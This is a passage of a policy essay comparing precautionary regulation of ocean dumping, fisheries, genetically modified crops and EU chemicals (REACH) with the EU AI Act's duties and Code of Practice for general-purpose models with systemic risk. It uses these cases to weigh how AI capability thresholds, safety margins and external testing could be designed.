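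Each state chooses its own figures, and the consequences of exceeding them have also varied. A South African government comparison of national levels for dredged sediment describes one system that requires special care above the lower level and effective isolation from the environment above the upper one. It describes others that prohibit dumping above the levels they set. The same sediment could therefore be acceptable in one port and forbidden in another, even though both countries have set numerical levels.

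The authority must set monitoring requirements before it issues a permit, and it should review permits regularly in light of the monitoring results. The Protocol bans the dumping of radioactive waste above minimal concentrations, even if the material is otherwise on the list. The parties must complete a scientific study and review this ban within 25 years of February 1994, and every 25 years after that. A fixed review date is unusual in a precautionary rule, but 25 years is far too long an interval for any technology that changes quickly.

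### What an AI threshold could borrow

An AI statute could copy parts of these rules almost unchanged. It could require a developer to state, before testing, what it will do if an evaluation reaches a given level. It could use a cheap screening test with a lower and an upper level, and reserve expensive studies for models that score between the two. For a model unlike any predecessor, it could follow the rule for new fisheries and allow a small release that expands as evidence comes in. The first limits would have to apply before release, however, whereas the fisheries rule requires them only "as soon as possible".

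The margin formula can be adapted too. A fish stock falls towards its limit, whereas a dangerous capability rises towards one, so the margin has to come off:

Trigger = limit × exp(−1.645 × σ)

If a capability were dangerous at 100 on some scale, a σ of 0.2 would put the trigger at 72 and a σ of 0.4 would put it at 52. A developer with the less precise tests would have to act at about half the dangerous level, which would give it a commercial reason to improve them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for safety margins, but a duty modelled on ICES would tie the size of the margin to the measured error.

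The arithmetic requires a known limit. ICES estimates its limits from years of data on how many fish spawned and how many of their young survived, and its experts still disagree about the method. Nobody has comparable data on how capable a model must be before it contributes to a catastrophe. For now, an AI limit would be a judgement, and an exact margin around it could make the result look more scientific than it is. Provisional levels with a duty to revise them, as in Annex II, suit AI better than the formula.

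AI capabilities can also change faster than fish stocks. ICES can usually wait a year or two between assessments because a long-lived stock contains fish of many ages and seldom collapses suddenly, but a new AI model may be far more capable than the last one its developer tested. σ measures only the error in the present test, so a margin for AI would also have to cover the growth in capability expected before the next one.

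The ban with a list of exceptions is harder to apply to AI. It suits waste because there are usually other ways to dispose of it and society loses little when dumping is blocked. Society loses more when a useful model is blocked. The listed exceptions are also familiar materials, while a frontier model is new almost by definition. A strict rule against releasing anything whose effects nobody can yet assess properly could therefore stop every frontier model.

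A depleted fish stock can often recover. The limit for Celtic cod is the smallest spawning stock from which scientists had seen some recovery, so it could be defined only after the stock had fallen that low and come back. The chance of recovery also makes a 5% risk of falling below the limit tolerable. A stock that ran this risk independently every year would have about a 40% chance of falling below its limit at least once in ten years, but managers could respond by closing the fishery. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. A legislature that borrowed the structure of the fisheries rule would need to set a risk level much lower than 5% for such irreversible harms.

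## Genetically modified crops: prior approval and the delays it produced

A genetically modified crop is harder to withdraw than a fishing quota because the plants can spread by seed and pollen. Governments therefore chose to require prior approval for these crops, in an international treaty and in European Union law. The EU then stopped approving them for several years, which is why they are the standard example of a precautionary rule that blocks a technology.

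### Advance informed agreement

Governments adopted the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* under the Convention on Biological Diversity in January 2000. It covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Its main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism that will enter the importing country's environment.

The exporter or its government first notifies the importing state in writing, describing the organism, the modification and any existing risk assessment. Within 90 days, the importing state must acknowledge the notification and say whether the shipment needs its written consent or may go ahead if at least 90 days pass without a further answer. The Protocol thus allows a state to treat its own silence as permission but does not require it to.

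The importing state must then ensure that a risk assessment precedes its decision, and it may require the exporter to carry out the assessment or pay for it. Under Annex III, the assessors identify any new characteristics of the organism that could cause harm, estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and combine these estimates into an overall risk. They compare the organism with its unmodified parent, since ordinary crops carry risks too. They then advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. If they remain uncertain, the state may ask for more information, impose safeguards or monitor the organism after release. Annex III warns against treating a lack of knowledge as proof of danger or safety, but it does not specify what risk is acceptable or how much information is enough.

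The importing state has 270 days from receiving the notification to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for information do not count. An extension must be for a defined period, but Article 10 sets no maximum. The state must give reasons for any decision except unconditional consent. Article 10 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and under Article 10(5) the state's failure to answer "shall not imply its consent", so the seed still cannot be imported.

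Under Article 10(6), a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of potential harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account, "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. This is broader than Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, because the harm need not be serious or irreversible and the measure need not be cost-effective. But Article 10(6) only permits such a decision, so a state facing uncertain evidence may refuse the seed or accept it with conditions.

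Article 11(8) repeats the clause for modified grain intended for food, animal feed or processing. Such grain makes up most of the trade, and the Protocol regulates it less strictly. A country that approves a crop for these uses at home must post the decision in a shared database, and importing states may then apply their own laws.

Under Article 12, an importing state may change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information, if it explains why. An exporter may ask for a review when circumstances change or new evidence appears, and the importing state must answer within 90 days. But unlike the WTO rule on provisional measures, the Protocol does not oblige a state that refused an import for lack of evidence to look for the missing evidence.

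### How European approvals stopped

The European system was older than the Protocol. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to the authority of one member state, which assessed the crop and, if satisfied, sent the file through the European Commission to the other states. If one of them objected, the Commission consulted its scientific committees and drafted a decision, and a committee of government representatives voted on it. Approval needed a qualified majority, in which larger states had more votes. If the committee did not approve the draft, it went to ministers in the Council. If they failed to act within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the draft.

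In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the Union had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Together they held 30 of the member states' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. Under the directive, blocking a favourable vote should only have returned the decision to the Commission. But the Commission did not push the drafts through the remaining stages, even though its scientific committees had given favourable opinions on a number of the waiting crops.

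Nobody formally adopted this moratorium. According to a case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the WTO panel that later examined it found that the five states "and/or the European Commission" had prevented approvals by their actions and omissions. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009), a legal and economic analysis of the case, describes the moratorium as a political decision to withhold approvals until governments had agreed on stricter rules. Those rules came in 2001 and 2003. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now assesses each food or animal feed application for the whole Union, but the Commission still drafts the decision and governments vote on it.

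### The WTO ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which together grew 80% of the world's modified crops, challenged the EU's moratorium in 2003. They argued that it had no scientific basis and had unduly delayed the approval of safe products, according to *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*, a report from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The European Commission replied that it had never banned safe products and had approved more than 30 modified foods and feeds.

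The panel reported in September 2006. It found that a general moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003, and it examined 27 individual products, mainly varieties of maize, oilseed rape, cotton, soybean and beet. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), records that the panel found undue delay in the approval procedure for 24 of the 27 products. The delay breached the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health.

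That was the only breach the panel found in the moratorium. It classified the moratorium as a procedural choice to postpone final decisions, not as a health measure, so the articles that require health measures to rest on scientific evidence did not apply. A government could have complied with the ruling by refusing a crop on time, although it would have had to defend the refusal with evidence.

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg lost on that point. They had restricted products that the Union had already approved, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre. The panel ruled against all these bans because none rested on a risk assessment that met the WTO definition, according to a WTO news item (2006). The states could not rely on the exception for provisional measures either, because the panel saw no sign that there was too little evidence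 for a risk assessment. A government that distrusted the European scientists' conclusions needed its own risk assessment to justify a ban.

In *European Communities* (2006), the WTO panel declined to take a position on the precautionary principle because it could settle the claims without one. It observed that most treaties containing the principle concern the environment, that questions remained about its precise definition, and that scholars disagreed about its status. The panel also considered the European request to take account of the Cartagena Protocol, but found it neither necessary nor appropriate to rely on the provisions cited.

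The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe, though their supporters have sometimes treated the ruling as a finding that they are. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a lawyer's summary of the panel's interim report, lists what the panel said it had not examined, including the safety of the products and the right to require approval before marketing. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing from an advocacy group on the European side, emphasises that the complainants had not challenged the EU's biosafety law itself.

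### Whether the delay was worth it

Defenders of the moratorium argue first from consent. They think the people of a country should be able to decide whether modified plants grow in its fields and enter its food. Scientists cannot settle that question by a vote. In 1999, European shoppers often could not tell which products contained modified plants. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the European side told the panel that it was defending the right to admit modified organisms only after carefully assessing their risks.

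They also argue that a mistaken approval may be irreversible, since modified plants can cross with wild relatives, and that the science was less settled than the complainants claimed. Part of this concern remains in the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to its preamble, careless cultivation of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or increase herbicide use, and plants bred to kill insects may also harm pollinators. The preamble also states that the herbicide problem arises whatever the breeding technique, which weakens the case for singling out modified crops.

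Critics say the EU's moratorium imposed costs with no demonstrated gain in safety. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year since 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The groups are an interested party, and some of the lost sales went to other suppliers. The United States also argued that the moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict trade in modified crops and hold back research.

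The critics are right that the moratorium held up applications regardless of the evidence for each crop, though it also led to labelling and tracing rules that gave consumers more choice. No study that a company could have submitted in 2000 would have ended the moratorium, so companies had no reason to do one. By contrast, the margins that ICES applies to fish stocks give the fleet a reason to support better data, which can lead to a larger catch. The case for consent is harder to dismiss, but it supports letting countries refuse crops openly, not leaving applications unanswered.

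### The repairs of 2015 and 2026

After the moratorium the Union resumed approving products, but slowly. According to a WTO news item (2010), it authorised 34 between the panel's establishment in 2003 and December 2010, or fewer than five a year. At the meeting described in that item, the United States complained that there had been no approvals since August. Governments still usually failed to reach a qualified majority for or against a product, so the Commission adopted the decisions itself.

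In 2015 the Union adopted a directive intended to separate consent from safety. It allows a member state to restrict or prohibit the cultivation of a modified crop on its territory even if the Union has authorised it. The state may rely on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, and does not have to claim that the crop is dangerous. More than half of the member states had used this opt-out by the end of 2015. It removed the need to present a political objection as a scientific one, but it covers only cultivation, so governments must still vote together on imported food and feed.

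Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that plants made with newer mutation techniques, including gene editing, fell under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms. In a 2021 study, the European Commission concluded that those rules were not fit for such plants, partly because laboratories cannot always tell an edited plant from a conventional one.

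The resulting regulation divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and it exempts them from the rules for modified organisms. A plant qualifies if it meets numerical criteria:

- targeted mutations may substitute or insert no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, but may delete any number;
- a sequence that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such mutations;
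- inserted genetic material must come from plants with which the species can be crossed, and must generally not interrupt an existing gene;
- the plant may carry no more than 20 modifications for each copy of its genome, so a plant with two copies may carry 40, and bread wheat, with six, may carry 120.

Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, however small the change. Any plant made with these techniques that does not qualify falls into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and an authorisation. Member states may ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, as The Brussels Times reports in *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

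For a category 1 plant, the applicant must prove that it meets the criteria. If the applicant wants to sell products from it, EFSA has 30 working days to check the evidence, and the Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. Governments only advise on that decision, so a minority cannot block it. For a field trial, a national authority checks the evidence, and other governments and the Commission have 20 days to raise reasoned objections about the criteria. If nobody objects, the authority must decide within ten working days, but the plant may not leave the laboratory without that decision.

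The check is fast, but it does not assess risk. The criteria measure how closely a plant resembles what breeding could produce, and legislators infer from the resemblance that the risks are similar. The criteria are a proxy for risk, much as a compute threshold is for AI. Legislators excluded herbicide tolerance, which suggests that they did not completely trust the proxy. The Commission may change the criteria as science advances, but it must first publish a report justifying the change.

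The European Parliament adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the existing rules govern these plants until then. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed requirements for applications.

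Slovakia has challenged the regulation before the Court of Justice, and German organic breeders have challenged it before the General Court, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (23 September 2026). *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the Austrian industry body for food made without genetic engineering, supports the Slovak case. It objects that most products of the new techniques will escape labelling and tracing, although category 1 seed must carry a label. The moratorium had ended with labelling rules for consumers, which the new regulation removes for part of the market.

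### Which features caused the delay

The delay in approving genetically modified crops depended on the procedure, whereas Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis is aimed at the principle itself. Prior approval alone was not enough to cause the European moratorium, because the Union approved crops under that requirement both before and after it. The burden of proof was not enough either, since applicants bore it throughout and will bear it under the fast procedure for category 1. The Cartagena Protocol did not cause the moratorium, because it entered into force only in September 2003, after the period that the panel examined.

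Approvals were delayed partly because no rule defined sufficient evidence. Applicants knew which documents to file but not what results would entitle them to approval, so an objecting government could always ask for more evidence or wait for new legislation. The 2026 criteria close this gap for category 1. Legislators could write them because they had conventional breeding as a standard of comparison. Such a standard is harder to find for a frontier model with new capabilities.

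The political vote after the scientific assessment also caused delay, because it allowed governments to withhold approval without disputing the scientists' findings or giving an alternative assessment. But the vote does not explain the whole delay. Governments remained divided after 2004, and approvals resumed anyway because the Commission used its power to decide without them.

The Commission had been able to wait because it faced almost no consequences for inaction. A company could sue, but the remedy was slow. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to market an insect-resistant maize for cultivation, and the General Court did not rule until 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The 2026 regulation gives applicants a quicker remedy when EFSA fails to act, because they can ask the Commission for a review within two months. It provides no similar review when the Commission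 is late.

The rule that silence is not consent left applicants, and anyone who would have benefited from the crops, to bear the consequences of the authorities' slowness, though it did not cause that slowness. Legislators could reverse the rule, as a bill in the United States would do for AI models by permitting release after a missed deadline, but the public would then bear the risk if an authority were overworked or obstructive. For a product that nobody can recall, it is safer to keep the rule and give the authority a reason to decide on time, for instance by requiring it to publish its reasons or by passing an overdue decision to another body.

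## Chemicals in the European Union: "no data, no market" and incomplete files

In the European Union, seed companies cannot sell a modified crop until an authority approves it, and slow authorities once kept crops off the market for years. Makers of industrial chemicals need no such approval. They submit a file of safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and they may sell the substance once the agency has confirmed that the file is complete or has let the deadline for objecting pass. The authorities seldom delay sales, but many files have turned out to lack the evidence the law requires.

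### A duty that starts at one tonne

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) is known as REACH, after the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Article 1(3) makes manufacturers, importers and industrial users responsible for ensuring that their substances "do not adversely affect human health or the environment". Under the same article, the regulation's provisions are "underpinned by the precautionary principle". The regulation also aims to promote competitiveness, innovation and alternative ways of assessing hazards (Article 1).

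Article 5 of the European Union's REACH regulation, headed "No data, no market", makes registration a condition of sale. The duty to register starts when a company makes or imports one tonne of a substance a year, even if no one suspects the substance is harmful. REACH therefore covers many substances that Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration* would not, although registration requires only information. It exempts polymers from registration and leaves uses in food and medicines to other laws.

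Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, since a chemical made in large quantities will usually reach more people and rivers. Like a compute threshold for AI, a tonnage threshold can miss dangerous cases. For example, a highly toxic substance made at 900 kilograms a year needs no registration.

### One substance from registration to restriction

REACH requires more information at each of four tonnage levels. A company that plans to make 150 tonnes a year of a new solvent must meet the requirements for that level and for every level below it.

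| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Gene mutations in bacteria, short-term toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 or more | A 28-day toxicity study, a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn offspring |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on reproduction across generations |

The company needs results for the first two levels before it registers the solvent. If it has no data yet for the third, it may submit a testing proposal instead. ECHA examines the proposal to prevent unnecessary animal testing. The company can therefore start selling before anyone has done the 90-day study.

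The company writes the file itself. Companies that make the same substance normally register together and share the data. ECHA's software then checks whether the file is complete, and ECHA staff check some parts by hand. Under Article 20 of REACH, this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. The entry for the 28-day study can pass if it contains a summary or a reason for omitting the study, even if the reason is weak. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production.

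ECHA rarely refuses a registration. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones in 2025, a refusal rate of about 1%. It refused companies that had failed to provide complete data or pay the fee. Its staff checked 31% of the files by hand.

ECHA assesses whether files are adequate in a separate compliance check, which covers only a sample of them. If it finds gaps in the solvent's file, it drafts a decision, consults the company and the member states, and then sets a deadline for the missing studies. Member states can also evaluate a substance that worries them and request information beyond the standard list.

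If the data show that the solvent damages fertility, the authorities have two ways to limit its use. They can propose a restriction, and must show that the risk is unacceptable. Or they can identify the solvent as a substance of very high concern and later place it on a list of substances that need authorisation. The burden of proof then moves to the company, which must justify each use.

Restriction and authorisation are both slow. ECHA's committees delivered no opinions on restrictions in 2025 because they were still working on two large proposals, one for PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. Companies filed about 230 applications for authorisation between 2021 and 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI) compounds, and a severe backlog developed, according to CIRS's *ECHA releases five-year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary of ECHA's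 report.

The quality of the file matters most for restrictions. An authority that has to prove a risk to fertility can do little without a fertility study, so a company whose file lacks an important study is better protected from a restriction than one that did the study and found a problem.

### What reviewers found in the files

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) reviewed the files together. According to BfR, the project covered more than 3,800 files for substances made or imported at 100 tonnes or more a year.

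The first report, Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2015), covered 1,932 files at 1,000 tonnes or more. According to ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015), the reviewers spent five months checking seven endpoints by hand. An endpoint is a property on which REACH requires data, such as toxicity to reproduction. The reviewers classed endpoints and whole files as compliant, non-compliant or "complex", meaning that the screening could not determine whether they complied, with a separate category for testing proposals. In BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, the German environment ministry's copy of the report, 42% of files are complex. In most of these, the company had submitted data on a different substance or a reason for omitting a test.

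A second phase examined the complex cases more closely. Its results came out in 2018, and Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* cites a subsequent Euractiv article whose headline put the share of non-compliant chemicals at 32%.

The third report, Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), covered substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. On average, the reviewers found 31% of the entries for an endpoint compliant, 24% non-compliant and 31% complex. CIRS's *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non-compliant* traces these figures to a subset of 500 files and eight endpoints, where the non-compliant share ranged from 9% for reproductive toxicity to 46% for ecotoxicity, the effects on wildlife.

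These figures are shares of entries, and the share of files with at least one fault must be larger. If every file needed an ecotoxicity entry, at least 46% of files had a fault, even if all the other faults were in the same files. If each of eight endpoints independently had a 24% chance of a fault, about 89% of files would have at least one. Faults probably cluster in the files of careless companies, so the true share is likely between 46% and 89%.

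ECHA's own checks have produced higher figures:

- By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked more than 1,000 files from the first registration deadline and found 69% non-compliant, according to BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*.
- In 2016, about 91% of the files it evaluated lacked important information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).
- In 2018, it asked for more information in 211 of 286 cases, or 74%, as the Food Packaging Forum reported.
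- In 2021, 93% of the files that received a full check needed more data on long-term effects, according to Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*.

ECHA selects files that are likely to have gaps, so these percentages are a poor guide to the average file, and the rise since 2013 may only mean that ECHA has become better at finding such files. The German figures are a better guide to the general standard.

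### The industry's reply

Much of the dispute is about the complex files. In a detailed response to the first report, the German chemical industry's association, VCI (2015), noted that the authorities had not yet analysed cases that relied on data from similar substances or on reasons for omitting a test. Companies argue that a missing test does not always mean missing evidence. REACH allows them to depart from the standard tests if they can justify it, and permits testing on vertebrate animals only as a last resort.

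The most common alternative is read-across, in which a company uses data on one substance to predict the effects of another. For example, if two solvents break down into the same product in the body, a long-term study of one may be enough to predict the effects of the other. A company and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether the two are similar enough, because this is a scientific judgement. A company that ordered every standard test as a precaution would use many animals to learn what it might have been able to predict. ECHA itself promotes such predictions, and in 2025 it released new models for a software toolbox that estimates toxicity from chemical structure.

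This is a reasonable defence of many complex files. It is much weaker for the files that the German reviewers classed as non-compliant, because they had kept uncertain cases out of that category. It also does not settle who should bear the risk while the two sides disagree. Under REACH the public bears it, because the substance stays on sale.

### Why an inadequate file was good enough

A company could register within weeks whether or not it had paid for all the studies. Any check on whether its file was adequate came much later. The German reviewers presented their first results in March 2015, for files dating from 2010.

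Companies seldom lost a registration either. ECHA invalidated or revoked registrations in 206 decisions in 2025, but its annual report links such decisions to companies that no longer exist, have given up the substance or are under EU sanctions. It does not mention poor data as a reason. When a company ignores a request for data, ECHA informs the national authorities, which are responsible for penalties.

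The incentive to submit a complete file can be weak. Suppose a study costs €100,000 and a file has a 5% chance of being checked. If a company that omits the study faces no penalty and only has to pay for the study when caught, omitting it costs €5,000 on average. For omission to cost more on average than doing the study, the penalty would have to exceed €1.9 million, or 19 times the price of the study. That threshold falls to €400,000 with a 20% chance of a check and €200,000 with a chance of one in three.

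The calculation ignores legal fees, damage to reputation and the companies that would obey the law anyway. But it suggests that more frequent checks are not enough to ensure compliance when a company that fails one usually just has to do the original work late. Suspending sales until the company submits the missing study would be a much stronger incentive. Laws that require AI developers to publish a safety framework carry a similar risk if nobody checks what the framework contains.

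### More checks after 2019

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising this to 20%, and the member states agreed unanimously. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (European Commission, 2020), whose notes cite the German review, made the change law. Under an action plan announced with the proposal, ECHA would screen every file submitted before the 2018 deadline and check at least 30% of substances, by 2023 for those above 100 tonnes and by 2027 for the rest (European Commission, 2019).

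ECHA met the 20% target. It had checked about 15,000 registrations by the end of 2023, or 21% of full registrations, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Checks More than 20 Percent of REACH Registration Dossiers for Compliance* (2024). The number is large partly because companies share data. In 2023, ECHA's 301 checks covered more than 1,750 registrations.

The pace has since slowed. In 2025 ECHA conducted 214 checks, 190 of them full ones, on 196 substances, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026). ECHA attributed its shortfall against the year's target of 200 concluded checks to IT problems and changes in its teams' capacity. Thirteen of the files came from companies that had opted out of a joint registration to submit their own data, and almost all of those were non-compliant.

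In the same year, companies registered 362 substances for the first time, which is more than ECHA checked. Only 40 substances were newly registered above 100 tonnes, so the comparison is less worrying for large volumes. According to a summary by CIRS, ECHA had checked 34.5% of the substances in that range by the end of 2025, but there was still substantial non-compliance in many files and a backlog in following up decisions. The summary also reports that 32% of imported mixtures broke the registration rules, so some sellers do not file the required paperwork.

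### What REACH achieved all the same

Under earlier European law, companies could keep selling substances already on the market before September 1981 without the tests required for newer ones. REACH ended that exemption in stages, and by the last deadline in May 2018 companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. Even from a poor file, the authorities can learn who sells a substance and in what quantities, and they can challenge the claims it contains.

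When ECHA challenges an incomplete file, it usually gets the missing information, though slowly. In a presentation on its first decade of evaluating files, ECHA reported 1,780 checks and 4,170 requests for information. Of 1,442 concluded evaluations, 1,235 (86%) ended with compliant information. Between 2021 and 2025 it issued a further 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 pieces of information, more than five per decision. Companies should have supplied most of this information at registration, but ECHA had a basis for requesting it only because they had a legal duty to provide it.

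Some of the information has led to action. The first decade of evaluation produced 73 proposals to review a substance's hazard classification. In 2025 ECHA screened 119 substances that companies had registered above 100 tonnes the year before, and found that 18 might need a harmonised classification or a restriction. Late data are still useful when a chemical's harm builds up gradually, because authorities can restrict it before most of the damage is done. Late data help less with substances such as PFAS, which stay in the environment long after sales stop.

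### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 and postponed it several times. One of its aims was to improve the compliance of registration files, according to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU. ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision* reports that the European industry association Cefic called the reform "absurd" when the Commission presented its ideas in April 2025. In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first version of the assessment for the revision.

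On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue its proposal to revise REACH, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She said that reopening REACH would be wrong when companies needed legal certainty. VCI welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. Critics saw the influence of lobbying. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society.

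The Commission now intends to simplify the rules through committees of national representatives and to improve enforcement at the borders and in the market. The committee procedure has already increased checks from 5% to 20%. But the rule that a complete file is enough to start selling is in the main text of REACH, and changing it would probably require the full legislative process, which the Commission has decided to avoid.

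## European AI law: duties on models with systemic risk

Like REACH, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets a company put its product on the market without an authority's approval. For the most capable AI models, the developer assesses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and sends its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can intervene later, but the developer does not have to wait for its response before releasing the model.

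The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk, its reference site for the Act.

### Which models carry the duties

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In July 2025 this threshold captured every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

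A company can contest the presumption, but it must then show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. These two rules make the threshold less crude than the one-tonne trigger in REACH. But the Commission can designate only models it knows about, and a company that trains an efficient model below the threshold has to judge for itself whether the capabilities are high-impact.

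The definition also compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model could leave the class because its rivals had improved, even if it was just as dangerous as before. The fixed number of operations prevents this for now. However, the Commission must amend that number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and raising it would release some older models from the duties.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A company planning a very large training run usually knows before training starts that the model will meet the condition, so the Commission may learn of the model months before anyone can use it.

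### The statute and the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets out the main duties. A company must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (wording as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*). Other duties cover cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and no test that a model must pass.

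Most of the detail on these duties comes from a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs describe the chapter as one way of complying with the Act. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

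Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed, according to the Finnish news report *Uudet tekoälymallit joutuvat EU:ssa syyniin ennen julkaisua* (dawn.fi). The Act requires companies to do their own assessment before release. It does not provide for the EU inspection that, according to the same report, new models would have to pass first.

### Tiers, acceptance criteria and the safety margin

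A company that signs the Code writes a safety and security framework. It must deal with four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so the company must decide in advance what would count as a more dangerous model. It then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimates when it will pass the highest tier it has reached so far, and justifies how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The tiers are capability thresholds,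 and the company may add risk estimates to them.

The company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm separately, but may do so in words. The Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores. Allowing words is realistic given the lack of data, but it also lets a company comply without stating a risk threshold in numbers.

The company must include a safety margin when it compares a model with its tiers. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, evaluations that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that users circumvent or switch off. The Code counts the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties, so a company whose earlier tests proved too optimistic should leave a larger margin. Unlike ICES's formula for fish stocks, the Code does not specify how large the margin should be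 for a given error.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development and use as well as release, it also applies to internal deployment, at least for companies that have signed.

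### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model, with two exceptions. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also be financially and managerially independent of the company.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk from it. The company may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model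 never had to go through the new assessment, much like the chemicals already on sale before 1981. The exception should seldom apply to frontier models, because they normally outscore their predecessors.

The other exception applies when a company has searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It may then go ahead, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A missing test should therefore count against release, much as a poor survey of a fish stock lowers the advised catch. But the company decides how much it counts, so a company in a hurry could make the adjustment very small.

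### The recital on the precautionary principle

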